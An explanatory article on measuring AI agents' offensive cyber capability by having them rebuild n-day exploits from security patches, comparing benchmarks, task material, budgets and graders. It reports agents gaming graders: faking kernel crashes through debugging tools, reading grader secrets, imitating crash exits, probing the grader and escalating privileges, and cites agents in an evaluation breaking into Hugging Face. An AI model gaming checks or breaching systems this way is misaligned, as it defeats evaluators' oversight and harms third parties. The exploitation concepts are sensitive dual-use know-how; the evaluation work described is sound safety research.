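# Rebuilding exploits from security patches as a test of AI offensive capability

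## What is an n-day exploit, and how does a patch reveal the bug?

An n-day exploit is a program or input that attacks a software flaw on a machine that still runs the old version after a fix has become public. AI researchers have begun to test AI systems by giving them the fix and asking them to work backwards to an attack. They treat the result as evidence of how dangerous a system could be in cyber offence.

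A vulnerability, or bug, is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something it should not. While the software's maintainers do not know about it, it has no fix and is called a zero-day. A RAND Corporation study of more than 200 vulnerabilities put the average life of an undetected one at 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Once the maintainers disclose or fix the bug, it becomes an n-day (sometimes called a "one-day"), and it remains one for as long as people run machines without the fix. The vendor normally publishes the fix with an advisory, a short notice that gives little more than the bug's type and severity.

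The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its arrival on users' machines. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and several other browsers, put each security fix in a public code repository before they test it and add it to the version most people use. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) measures the gap up to the day the update ships, which excludes any time users take to restart the browser. By that measure, Chrome's gap averaged 35 days before Google moved to fortnightly updates and about 15 days afterwards. Google switched to weekly updates in August 2023. Fixes to Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers and Android phones, must also be added to each distributor's own copy. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports delays of dozens of days in many cases and more than half a year in some.

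### Why the fix points to the flaw

A patch usually changes the code at or near the flaw. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space with room for fifty characters without checking its length. The fix may be a single new line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see from that line where the flaw was and what kind of input triggers it. This comparison is called patch diffing, and its result is a patch diff. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the patch a "roadmap" to the bug, and for that reason consider n-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways.

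Some patches reveal less than others. If the repair makes more room for the name instead of refusing long ones, an attacker can't read the forbidden input from the patch. Much commercial software is also distributed only as machine instructions, without the variable names and structure that make source code readable, and build tools may arrange those instructions differently from one version to the next even where the logic has not changed. Specialists therefore use comparison programs that look for differences in logic, then separate the security fix from the other changes in the update. For one Microsoft patch from the 2000s, such a program listed 21 changed functions and 5 new ones, while for another it listed a single changed function. An advisory that gives the type of bug helps, because specialists can discard changes that do not fit.

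### From patch to control

After locating the bug, an attacker has to trigger it by constructing an input, such as a web page, a file or a series of requests, that gets through the program's normal processing and reaches the faulty code in the state that makes it fail. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from a firm that rebuilt exploits from patches a couple of times a month, describes getting an input to the faulty function as the hardest part of the work. In an operating system, the difficulty is often sequence and timing. Most Linux kernel bugs take several requests to the system to trigger, and many depend on two operations overlapping at the right moment. An input that triggers the bug is called a proof of concept (PoC), and it typically causes a crash.

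A crash is still far from an exploit. Many browser and kernel bugs are memory-handling errors, and the program crashes because the bug has corrupted its memory in an uncontrolled way. An attacker who can only cause a crash can stop the program but not control it. Control requires a primitive, a limited but controllable ability such as reading or writing a memory location of the attacker's choice. Some bugs never provide a primitive, and others provide a weak one that the attacker has to build into a stronger one.

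The attacker must then get past mitigations, which are built-in defences that make bugs harder to use without removing them. Random memory addresses are a common example. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory gains little without knowing where the important things are, and so needs a second primitive that leaks an address. Mandiant, Google's threat-intelligence firm, found that attackers quickly took up a 2023 flaw in a WordPress payments plugin once an exploit was available, but took much longer to use a 2023 memory flaw in Fortinet's network security software, despite its immediate publicity and public exploits. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant attributes the difference partly to the several such protections that the Fortinet systems typically had in place. The attacker must defeat the mitigations to reach the usual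 goal, which is to run their own code or to raise their privileges from ordinary user to administrator.

*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) turns this progression into a scale for measuring AI systems. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the changed code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives that work inside one confined region of memory, gaining primitives that work across the program's whole memory, and taking control. Lee and Brumley object that many earlier tests counted a crash as success and so could not distinguish systems that could only crash a program from those that could take control of it. Anthropic's own figures suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Its strongest model at the time triggered 14 of 18 patched Firefox bugs but built working exploits for only 8.

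### The layers of a browser and an operating system

Nearly every web page comes with a script, so browsers constantly run untrusted code. They run it in a script engine (V8 in Chrome, SpiderMonkey in Firefox). The engine is the part of the browser most exposed to hostile input, and Xiao and colleagues describe it as the most common entry point in real browser attacks. V8 has a heap sandbox, which confines the damage from a memory bug to one region of the program's memory.

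The browser also runs the engine in a separate process with very few rights, called a process sandbox. Code in the sandbox cannot freely open the user's documents or control the machine, and must go through a more privileged part of the browser to do such things. All programs run on top of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices and decides what each process may do. The Linux kernel is monolithic, meaning its file systems, networking and device drivers all run together with full privileges, so a bug in any of them can compromise the whole system.

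An attacker who defeats the script engine therefore controls a process that is allowed to do very little. Vendors design the layers so that one bug should not be enough, and going further normally takes another bug, either in the privileged part of the browser or in the kernel. Kernel bugs often help only someone who can already run a program on the machine as an ordinary user, as is the case for all 21 of the Windows kernel bugs that Anthropic used in its tests. An attacker can combine the two kinds in an exploit chain, using the browser bug to start running code and the kernel bug to escape the restrictions on that code and take control of the system.

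### The first automatic attempts

The idea of having a machine derive an attack from a patch predates today's AI systems. In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, described programs that did this for one family of bugs, in which software accepts inputs it should reject and the fix adds the missing check. The paper defines the task in terms of the old program *P*, the patched program *P′*, and a safety policy φ, which is a rule that labels any run of a program safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input *x* such that φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P′*(*x*)) = safe.

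They succeeded on all five of the Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes. The fastest took under 30 seconds, including the comparison of the two versions. For three of the bugs, they knew of no public exploit. They concluded that defenders should regard anyone who holds a patch as already "armed with an exploit". This put many machines at risk before they could be patched, because an earlier measurement they cited had found that it took about 24 hours for 80 per cent of the machines served by Windows Update to check in. They proposed that vendors disguise their changes, deliver patches faster, or send them out encrypted and release the key to everybody at once.

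How much they had automated depends on what counts as an exploit. They counted any input that violates the safety policy, even one that only crashes the program. Three of their five results only crashed the program at first, and gave control of it only after repeated launches of the attack. A fourth froze the machine. Errata Security replied within weeks that the paper was "a bit overstated" because it had automated only one of the five steps from a patch to a working exploit, and that step usually takes a person a few minutes. The criticism is fair for the crashes but less fair for the fifth result, which read files from protected folders on a web server, because the bug allowed an attacker to do nothing more. Brumley also co-wrote the 2026 scale described above, on which a crash reaches only the second of five tiers.

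### How long people needed

Any claim that AI has sped up this work depends on an estimate of how fast humans do it. Xiao and colleagues describe patch diffing as historically slow, specialised work that gave defenders time, but two of their examples do not hold up well.

One example is WannaCry, the ransomware outbreak that disrupted hospitals in England on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the US National Security Agency had found the bug and written the exploit before Microsoft knew of it, and a group called the Shadow Brokers released it to the public, so the attackers did not build it from the patch. The 59-day gap does show how long machines can stay open to attack after a fix is issued. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* lists critical alerts in March and April that told health organisations to install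 the patch.

The other is a Mandiant analysis, from which Xiao and colleagues take the figure that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 and found that attackers first used 42 per cent of them, or about 25, after the patch. It reports 12 per cent in the first week after the patch and a further 15 per cent within the month. If these are shares of all 60, which fits the paper's remark that more than a quarter fell within a month, they add up to about 16 bugs. In that case 16 of the 25 took less than a month, and Xiao and colleagues have the figure reversed. The dates are also those of the first reported attack, and an attacker may have had the exploit ready well before then.

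The RAND study gives better evidence on building time, with a median of 22 days from the discovery of a bug to a fully working exploit. Its developers knew about the bugs they started from but had no patch to guide them. *State of exploit development*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some 11,000 published exploits appeared on average 37 days after the patch, though they may have been finished earlier. Errata Security wrote in 2008 that for a major new bug, somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch. These figures suggest that a skilled team with a prominent target needs about a day, and that an ordinary bug takes several weeks. This baseline is harder to beat than 59 days, but Anthropic's model still beat it by building its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour.

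Mandiant also publishes a running average of the time from patch to first attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22, as Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reported, and then to 5 in 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at minus 7 days. The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before the patch. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 bugs in the 2023 sample. The fall therefore reflects both a growing share of zero-days and quicker use of n-days, so it doesn't measure how fast people turn patches into exploits.

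### Proxy tests

Governments and AI developers are concerned about whether an AI system could break into real, well-defended computers, possibly through bugs that nobody else has found. Testing this directly is awkward because evaluators have no list of unknown bugs to check results against, each bug found is itself a hazard, and a bug no longer counts as unknown once its maintainers have fixed it. Evaluators therefore use a proxy test, which measures something safe and repeatable in place of the capability itself, as doctors measure blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke.

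Rebuilding an exploit from a patch is a proxy of this kind. It leaves out finding the bug, which the patch reveals, as well as choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. But evaluators get both a vulnerable and a repaired version of the same program, which they can run on an isolated machine as often as they like. Anthropic ran three of its models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox bugs to see how consistently they could trigger them. Lee and Brumley pinned every software component of their test environments to a set date, so that someone who rebuilds an environment years later will get the same bug, behaving in the same way.

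## What is the agent given, and what must it produce?

An agent in these tests is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can work through many steps without human help. It must submit an input or a program that produces a specified effect on the vulnerable version. Evaluators choose how much to tell the agent about the bug, what effect to require, which bugs to include and when to stop an attempt. Such choices can triple an agent's score on the same set of bugs.

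Xiao and colleagues ran one test on Firefox and another on the Windows kernel, while Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench around V8. Pu and colleagues built K-REPRO, a system that starts from a fixing commit (the recorded code change that repairs a bug, together with its author's message). Other tests begin closer to the exploit. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give the agent a PoC and have it continue from there. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce KEX-bench, where each task requires one specific primitive in a Linux or Windows kernel and is set both with and without a PoC.

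| Test | Target | Material given | Material withheld | Required result | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 patched bugs in the script engine, run outside the browser | Source diff without its regression test; component name; severity rating; builds from before and after the fix | Advisory; the bug reporter's PoC; the rest of the bug ticket | A crash in the old build only; then, starting from that PoC, code execution | 3 million tokens per attempt at each stage; 3 attempts |
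| Anthropic, Windows (Xiao and colleagues) | 21 patched kernel bugs | Old and new machine code; a diff of the two; decompiled old version; public debug symbols; advisory | Source code, which Microsoft does not publish | A system crash; then full system privileges | 3 attempts; no stated limit on each |
| ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) | 41 patched V8 bugs, heap sandbox on | Full source diff with any regression test; short description; source code; old and new builds | Reference PoC | As many as possible of 16 capabilities, up to code execution | 300 turns; best of 3 attempts |
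| ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) | 898 bugs: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | PoC; description; source code; vulnerable build | Patch, by default | Code execution through the given bug | 2 hours; 1 attempt |
| KEX-bench without PoC (Jang and colleagues) | 45 tasks on 40 Linux and Windows kernel bugs | Description; patch; name of the required primitive | Reference PoC | The named primitive | 200 tool calls (Linux) or 300 (Windows); 1 attempt |
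| KEX-bench with PoC (Jang and colleagues) | The same 45 tasks | The same, plus a reference PoC | — | The named primitive | The same |
| K-REPRO (Pu and colleagues) | 100 Linux kernel bugs that researchers had already exploited | Fixing commit with its message; vulnerable kernel and its source | Any advisory, further description or PoC | A kernel crash | 10 hours, no cost limit; 1 attempt, with some repeats |

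### How each piece of material changes the task

An agent given a source diff can find the bug mostly by reading, so Lee and Brumley do not treat reaching the changed code as a result in itself. The choice of diff is also a hint, because the evaluators have already picked out a security fix, while an attacker watching a public repository has to recognise one among ordinary changes. In 13 of K-REPRO's 100 cases, the commit message does not describe a bug that anyone could trigger, and some of these messages describe the change as a simplification. The agent still knows that it is looking at a vulnerability because it is told to reproduce one.

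Commit messages also help the agent. Of the messages, 79 acknowledge a triggerable problem and 8 give the steps that trigger it. When Pu and colleagues removed all the messages and kept only the code changes, the share of bugs their stronger model set-up could trigger fell from 56 to 39 per cent, and the weaker one's fell from 47 to 36. Two identical runs of the stronger set-up differed by only four percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Removing only the 13 uninformative messages made almost no difference.

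An advisory gives similar help in a more standard form. The Windows agents had Microsoft's advisory, which includes a short list of questions and answers. The Firefox agents had no advisory but got Mozilla's severity rating, which appears to come from a restricted bug ticket that outsiders could not read. Research benchmarks can include more detailed descriptions than a vendor's notice. For some of ExploitGym's kernel bugs, Wang and colleagues based the description on a write-up by a researcher who had exploited the bug, after removing the exploitation details.

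When only machine code is available, a decompiler turns it back into something like source code. Public debug symbols match addresses to functions, which restores some of the lost names and lets the agent see which named function changed. Anthropic ran the decompiler and the comparison tool in advance. This took about two hours for all the files and is not included in the agents' recorded times.

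No test isolates how much harder the work is without source code. Xiao and colleagues call it substantially harder, yet their strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered a larger share of the Windows bugs than of the Firefox ones. That comparison is weak evidence because the bugs were different and only the Windows agents had the advisory. Jang and colleagues recorded much lower scores on Windows than on Linux but decline to attribute the gap to the operating system, because their Windows tasks also required a different primitive and used different tools.

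An agent given a PoC doesn't have to work out how to trigger the bug, but it still has to get from a crash to control. KEX-bench is the cleanest test of a PoC's value because it uses the same tasks with and without one. Across 11 pairings of a model with an agent program, agents solved 37 of 495 attempts (7%) without a PoC and 113 of 495 (23%) with one. Some PoCs provide little information. For example, one of ExploitGym's V8 inputs triggers an internal check in a developers' build but produces only a harmless error in the normal one.

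Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default in ExploitGym to simulate realistic conditions. In an n-day attack, however, the patch is public and a proof of concept often is not. The default better fits someone who holds a crashing input for an unfixed bug, or a defender who has received one and wants to know how serious the bug is. The scores are therefore evidence about building exploits in general, and only indirect evidence about building them from patches.

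A memory error can have no visible effect, so several of the tests use builds that check every memory access and halt at the first violation. Anthropic similarly set up its Windows machines to crash immediately. These settings make it easier to trigger a visible crash than in the version that users run. They also stop an exploit before it can succeed, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt their ordinary programs without the checks.

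### The hint inside the patch

Developers often add a regression test to a fix. This is a small input that used to trigger the bug, which they run against each later version to check that the bug has not come back. The test is usually in the same diff as the repaired code. It may already be a PoC for the old version, or most of one, and an agent can copy it without working out why the bug occurs.

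Xiao and colleagues deleted the maintainers' tests from the Firefox diffs. Lee and Brumley considered doing the same for V8 but decided it was cleaner to keep each commit whole. They acknowledge that many of their patches include a test that triggers a basic capability, and they rest their main conclusions on what agents achieve beyond a crash. A crash in Anthropic's Firefox test is therefore stronger evidence than a crash in ExploitBench that the agent worked out from the fix how to trigger the bug. But Anthropic's figures may slightly understate the threat, because an attacker reading the same public diff would have had the tests. Neither group measured how much the tests help.

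ExploitGym includes the same material in the task. ClusterFuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, keeps the inputs that trigger the V8 bugs it finds private, so Wang and colleagues recovered inputs from the tests that came with the patches and gave them to the agents as PoCs.

### Which bugs go in

K-REPRO takes all its bugs from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. Every bug in the set has been exploited before, so no agent can have failed because the task was impossible in principle. Pu and colleagues kept the 100 of 116 cases whose fix was in the main Linux code and whose vulnerable kernel would start in their set-up. The highest attainable score may still be slightly below 100. They examined 13 bugs that no configuration had triggered and attributed 3 of the failures to the test environment, such as differences in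 kernel settings.

ExploitGym includes kernelCTF bugs as well, but most of its tasks come from automated bug-finding services or public bug reports, and nobody has shown that all of them can lead to code execution. Mythos Preview, the best performer, solved 157 of the 898 tasks. When Wang and colleagues pooled every model's successes, including some from longer runs, the total was 239. The number of solvable tasks is therefore between 239 and 898, so Mythos Preview solved between 17 and 66 per cent of them. If scores level off in future, it will be hard to tell whether the models have stopped improving or have already solved all the exploitable bugs.

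Because the highest achievable score is unknown, it is also hard to tell whether a model was right to give up. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable. They may have been correct on some tasks, but they score zero either way. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in this setup because models are less likely to have seen complete solutions in training.

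Experts could not reliably identify the impossible tasks for removal. Microsoft rated 14 of Anthropic's 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploitation, yet Mythos Preview gained full privileges from one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Lee and Brumley report that the model achieved much more on some V8 bugs than experienced exploit researchers had expected. Their scale reduces the problem by giving credit for partial progress, but the highest capability each bug allows is still unknown.

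The source of the bugs can raise or lower scores, depending on whether the agent must trigger a bug or exploit it. Automated testing finds bugs by running huge numbers of generated inputs, so a set built from its reports favours bugs that are easy to trigger. K-REPRO triggered 67 per cent of a set of Linux bugs found this way, against 56 per cent of the kernelCTF set. However, bugs found by automated testing can be harder to exploit. Agents in ExploitGym had more success with V8 bugs that people had reported than with those from ClusterFuzz, many of which were shallow crashes with no clear use to an attacker.

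### When the attempt ends

Evaluators can limit an attempt by turns, time, tokens or money. Lee and Brumley limit turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. They argue that a cost limit penalises models with higher token prices, and that a time limit penalises models that happen to be served slowly that day. As evidence, they cite ExploitGym, where the number of turns taken within the two-hour limit varied eightfold between models.

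That figure overstates the effect of speed. The low end of the spread appears to be Opus 4.7, which averaged 54 calls per task because it tended to give up, after an average of 14 minutes. The fastest model in ExploitGym made about two and a half times as many calls per minute as the slowest.

Turns also vary in size. In ExploitBench, the amount of text models wrote per turn varied about threefold, and Lee and Brumley instruct the models to make several tool calls in one response where they can. Under the same limit of 300 turns, the average attempt cost $0.77 with the cheapest model and $204 with the most expensive. A turn limit is suitable for comparing models' skill, but estimating what an attacker could afford also requires the cost.

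K-REPRO's ten-hour limit hardly matters, since every success of its stronger set-up came within 34 minutes. ExploitGym's two-hour limit has more effect, as the two strongest models ran out of time on 24 and 36 per cent of tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, the older Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past the second hour. The shorter limit therefore understates the stronger model's ability more than the weaker one's. Jang and colleagues reran five failed Windows tasks with 600 tool calls instead of 300, and one succeeded, at call 317. They had also rewritten the instructions, so the extra calls may not fully explain that success.

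### How "best of three" raises a score

An agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Suppose it solves a task in 40 per cent of attempts. The chance that three independent attempts all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.784. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the agent would score about 78 on 100 such tasks, compared with about 40 if it had one attempt at each.

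An agent with a chance *p* of success on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. With three attempts, a 5 per cent chance rises to 14 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance rises to almost 100 per cent. The increase is largest for tasks of middling difficulty, and peaks when the chance of success on each attempt is very close to 40 per cent.

Repeated attempts raise scores less on real test sets, because tasks differ in difficulty. Jang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five more times on all the KEX-bench tasks with a PoC. On Linux it solved 40.8 per cent of tasks per run on average, and 84 per cent at least once. The formula, which assumes equally hard tasks, predicts 93 per cent. On Windows it averaged 24 per cent per run and solved 35 per cent at least once, where the formula predicts 75. The agent mostly solved the same few Windows tasks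 in each run. K-REPRO shows a similar pattern. Two full runs solved 56 and 52 bugs, and 63 between them. A third try at the failures added one more, and further tries added none. A reader therefore cannot convert a best-of-three score into a single-attempt score without the results of the separate runs.

Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable for estimating a threat, because an attacker rebuilding an exploit on a private machine can try repeatedly without anyone noticing and needs only one success. The failed attempts still cost money. Mythos Preview averaged $204 per attempt in ExploitBench, so three attempts at each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000. It reached code execution on 18 of them, which works out to roughly $1,400 per success.

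Lee and Brumley credit a model with every capability it reached in any of three attempts on a bug, even if no single attempt reached them all. This is more generous than counting only the best attempt. They ran Anthropic's models five times but counted only three runs, to match the other companies' models.

Anthropic also applies the rule to speed. For each Firefox bug, Xiao and colleagues add the shortest of three times for triggering it to the shortest of three times for turning the proof of concept into an exploit. This is how they get just under an hour for the first exploit. An attacker would have to run several attempts at once to match that time reliably.

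## How does a grader know that an exploit is real?

An agent's claim of success isn't proof, so evaluators rely on a grader, an automatic check that decides whether a submission worked. A grader can test only for effects, such as a crash or the return of a secret number, and an agent can produce these without exploiting the patched bug. It may crash the program through an unrelated fault, or build a working exploit for a different bug in the same unpatched version. It may also satisfy the check without attacking the program, for instance by finding the expected answer on the test machine. AI researchers call this last behaviour reward hacking.

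Evaluators have had to deal with faked exploits. Pu and colleagues found four cases in which an agent used K-REPRO's debugging tools to tamper with the running kernel, causing a crash unrelated to the bug. In early prototypes of ExploitBench, a submission could read the grader's secrets from disk or imitate the exit of a crashed program, and Lee and Brumley fixed both flaws. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave agents compiled programs with no source code or advisory. They warn that agents can use the skills they need to attack the target to attack the test itself, and cite the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

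### Running the old and the new build

The most common safeguard is to run the submission on both the vulnerable and the fixed build, and accept it only if it crashes the vulnerable build and not the fixed one. An unrelated bug would normally remain after the fix and crash both. The rule follows the definition that Brumley and colleagues gave in 2008. Anthropic applies the same rule to its Firefox exploits, which must work on the old build and fail on the new one.

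Comparing the two builds proves less when more has changed between them. Lee and Brumley build V8 from the code just before and just after the fix. Anthropic's two Firefox builds come from different releases, and Mozilla fixed 15 of the 18 bugs in the same release, Firefox 148, so an input that triggered one of those 15 could pass as a PoC for another. Xiao and colleagues used a model and manual inspection to remove duplicate exploits, but do not report doing so for the crashes. In CyberBinGym, the median change between the two versions is about 1,000 lines of source code in some 30 files, so Wijayadi and colleagues also require the crash to be of the type that the original bug causes. They check this on instrumented builds that the agents never receive.

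A fixed build may also avoid crashing because it fails to start or never reads the input. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes security tasks for a language model that guard against this by requiring ordinary inputs to run correctly on both builds. Crash checks can also miss a submission that triggers the bug without crashing either build. For example, some V8 bugs are in the compiler, which turns frequently used scripts into machine instructions. These bugs usually make the compiler produce wrong instructions, which need not cause an immediate memory error. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that their crash checks miss such cases, so the number of crashes understates how often agents trigger these bugs.

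K-REPRO does not use the comparison and counts any kernel crash. Pu and colleagues give two reasons. One kernel bug can cause several different crashes, so a program cannot easily tell whether two crashes have the same cause. Their agents also attack the kernel only through ordinary programs, so a crash means that the agent has triggered some kernel bug. To check that it was the right bug, Pu and colleagues read the kernel logs and tool records of every success in the stronger set-up's first run. They confirmed that the crashes occurred at the intended point, reclassified the four artificial crashes as failures, and added rules to their scoring script to catch similar cases in all other runs. People therefore checked the successes behind the stronger set-up's score of 56 per cent, while the weaker set-up's 47 per cent relies on the script.

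### Secrets that change on every run

A crash doesn't prove that an exploit gives the attacker control. Graders usually test for control by placing a random value where only a working exploit could reach it and asking for the value back. To test whether an agent can read memory inside V8's heap sandbox, ExploitBench writes a random 32-bit number to a location and asks the submission to return it. A blind guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. To test whether an exploit can write to memory on Windows, KEX-bench chooses a location and a value for each task, then checks whether the value is there. Anthropic and ExploitGym test for code execution in a similar way, by storing a secret where the attacked program isn't permitted to read.

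Evaluators have to regenerate secrets and memory addresses because an agent may spend hours on the same machine. It could observe one and write it into its submission, which would then pass even if the exploit couldn't read memory. ExploitBench runs each submission three times, with new secrets and a new memory layout for each run, and credits a capability only if all three runs succeed.

Lee and Brumley accept that this rule undercounts unreliable exploits. If rounds are independent, an exploit that works 80 per cent of the time passes all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). However, an agent can submit as often as it likes within its 300 turns, and it keeps any credit it earns. An exploit that works half the time passes one submission in eight, but has about a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten submissions (1 − 0.875¹⁰). The rule therefore protects well against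 copied values but provides only weak evidence that an exploit is reliable.

After the runs, Lee and Brumley audited the transcripts and submissions with a program that looked for 11 kinds of problem. In 615 runs, it found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses. None of them earned credit, because the real addresses changed between rounds. Not all of these submissions were attempts to cheat. Lee and Brumley's example is an obvious placeholder, the kind a programmer types in before knowing the real address. The program also flagged 19 attempts to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges and 2 attempts to write outside the agent's workspace, all of which the test environment blocked.

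The audit also appears incomplete. Nine models with three attempts at each of 41 bugs make 1,107 runs in the main setting, but the audit's 615 runs are exactly the number five models would produce. Lee and Brumley matched their runs of Anthropic's four models to an existing panel of five models from other companies. If the audit covered only that panel, it left out Mythos Preview, the only model that repeatedly reached code execution.

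Jang and colleagues tested their graders before relying on them, running the Linux checks of KEX-bench three times on each of 108 prepared cases. These included genuine solutions, failures, deliberate attempts to fool the check, and cases where the check could not work properly and should refuse credit. All 324 runs gave the expected result. Such a test can cover only the tricks its designers thought of, but it gives more reason to trust a grader than no test at all.

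### Grading on a clean machine

An agent may change the settings of its machine, leave files behind or attach a debugger while it works, and its exploit may depend on these changes. Graders therefore run the submission elsewhere. For the Windows bugs, Anthropic recompiles the agent's source code and runs it as an ordinary user on a new virtual machine. ExploitBench's agents may alter and rebuild their own copy of V8, but the grader uses an untouched one.

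K-REPRO's script looks for crashes in the log of the virtual machine the agent has been working on, so an agent could produce a false success by tampering with the debugger. Rerunning each PoC on a fresh machine without a debugger would have exposed the four artificial crashes without anyone having to read the transcripts.

### Sixteen capabilities in place of one pass mark

Even a sound check gives limited information if it returns only a pass or a fail. ExploitBench instead uses a scale of 16 capabilities, each with its own check. Lee and Brumley number its tiers so that tier 1 is the most serious.

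| Tier | Capabilities | How the grader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Reaching the code | Run the patched function; run the patched lines | A record of which lines of the program ran |
| 4. Triggering the bug | Make the two builds end differently; cause a memory error that a checking tool detects; crash the old build while the new one exits normally | Runs on the old and new builds |
| 3. Primitives inside the heap sandbox | Find an object's address; make the engine treat a chosen address as an object; read memory; write memory | Random challenges in three rounds |
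| 2. Primitives across the whole program | Reveal the location of the program's code, of its standard library and of its stack (the working memory for function calls); read any memory; write any memory | Random challenges in three rounds |
| 1. Control | Redirect the program to an address that the grader picks; run code of the attacker's choice | Effects that an ordinary script cannot produce, with new random values in each round |

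If graders counted only code execution, all eight publicly released models would score zero in the main setting, even though some stop at a crash and others gain control of memory inside the heap sandbox. This would hide as much as counting only crashes. The scale separates these cases, so it can show a model improving well before it builds a complete exploit. Escaping the heap sandbox is a separate step, so the results also show whether the sandbox held. Lee and Brumley suggest that defenders could use the same information to decide which bug reports to deal with first.

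The steps are not equally difficult, and agents don't always complete them in order. In the successful run that Lee and Brumley trace in detail, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the sandbox before it produced a qualifying crash. The highest tier reached is therefore more informative than the number of capabilities, which gives reaching the patched code the same weight as running the attacker's own code.

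Tests also differ in what they accept as code execution. ExploitGym provides a privileged helper program that prints the secret, and accepts any exploit that makes the attacked program run it. ExploitBench requires the attacker's code to produce a specific effect on V8's main thread, where a remote attacker's script would run. This rules out shortcuts through features that exist only in test versions of V8. But ExploitBench's check works only for V8 and rejects some genuine exploits, including those that finish by launching an existing program. Lee and Brumley concede that ExploitGym's check is better for counting how many bugs allow any code execution.

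### Exploiting the wrong bug

An agent can obtain a secret that requires a real exploit without using the bug it was given. Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym therefore records separately whether the agent submitted the secret (a flag capture) and whether it also used the given bug to get it (a success).

| Model | Flags captured | With the assigned bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
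| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Across the seven models, 206 of the 575 captured flags (36 per cent) came from a bug other than the assigned one. The choice of measure also affects the comparison between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 7 per cent fewer flags than Mythos Preview, but had 24 per cent fewer successes with the assigned bug.

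Wang and colleagues read the transcripts to see why agents had switched bugs. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one, such as neighbouring code with weaker checks. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug could not be exploited and looked for another, which is relevant to whether such agents could find unknown bugs. Some agents may also have remembered known flaws in the old version.

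Whether these cases should count depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who wants to take over an unpatched machine does not care which bug works, so the flag count better measures the danger to that machine. But a defender assessing a particular bug needs to know whether an agent can exploit that bug, and the flag count measures this poorly. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter count for this reason, and because it holds the task constant across models.

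CyberBinGym is more lenient because it accepts exploits of bugs other than the patched one. Wijayadi and colleagues read the transcript of each run that captured a flag, and reject the flag if the agent obtained it directly from the test environment or through a feature of the program that already runs commands. Of the 26 successful exploits, 17 drew directly on what the agent had learned from the patch, 7 exploited something else after the patch had influenced the search, and 2 were unclear. In 4 of the 7 that exploited something else, the agent had judged the patched bug too weak to be useful. The abstract describes the strongest agent as exploiting the "target vulnerability" in 20 per cent of tasks, which is too strong if any of that agent's exploits used a different bug.

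ExploitBench may also give credit for exploiting the wrong bug. Lee and Brumley describe its checks as aligned with the intended bug by design, and they compare the vulnerable and fixed builds when checking for a crash. For the primitives, however, they describe running the submission on the vulnerable build and testing what it can do, and they don't mention requiring it to fail on the fixed build. If there is no such requirement, an agent that exploited another flaw in the old version of V8 would earn the same credit. The rate at which agents switched bugs in ExploitGym suggests that this could matter, though ExploitBench's agents had the patch and so had more reason to stay with the assigned bug.

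For some software, a fixed rule can identify which bug an exploit used. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests attacks on websites, where each flaw belongs to a particular address on the site. Its grader first checks that the attack had a real effect, for example by reading a random string from a database, and then compares the address with the reference. Memory bugs are harder to match this way because an exploit may pass through many parts of a program and crash it far from the original error.

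### Fixed checks and model judges

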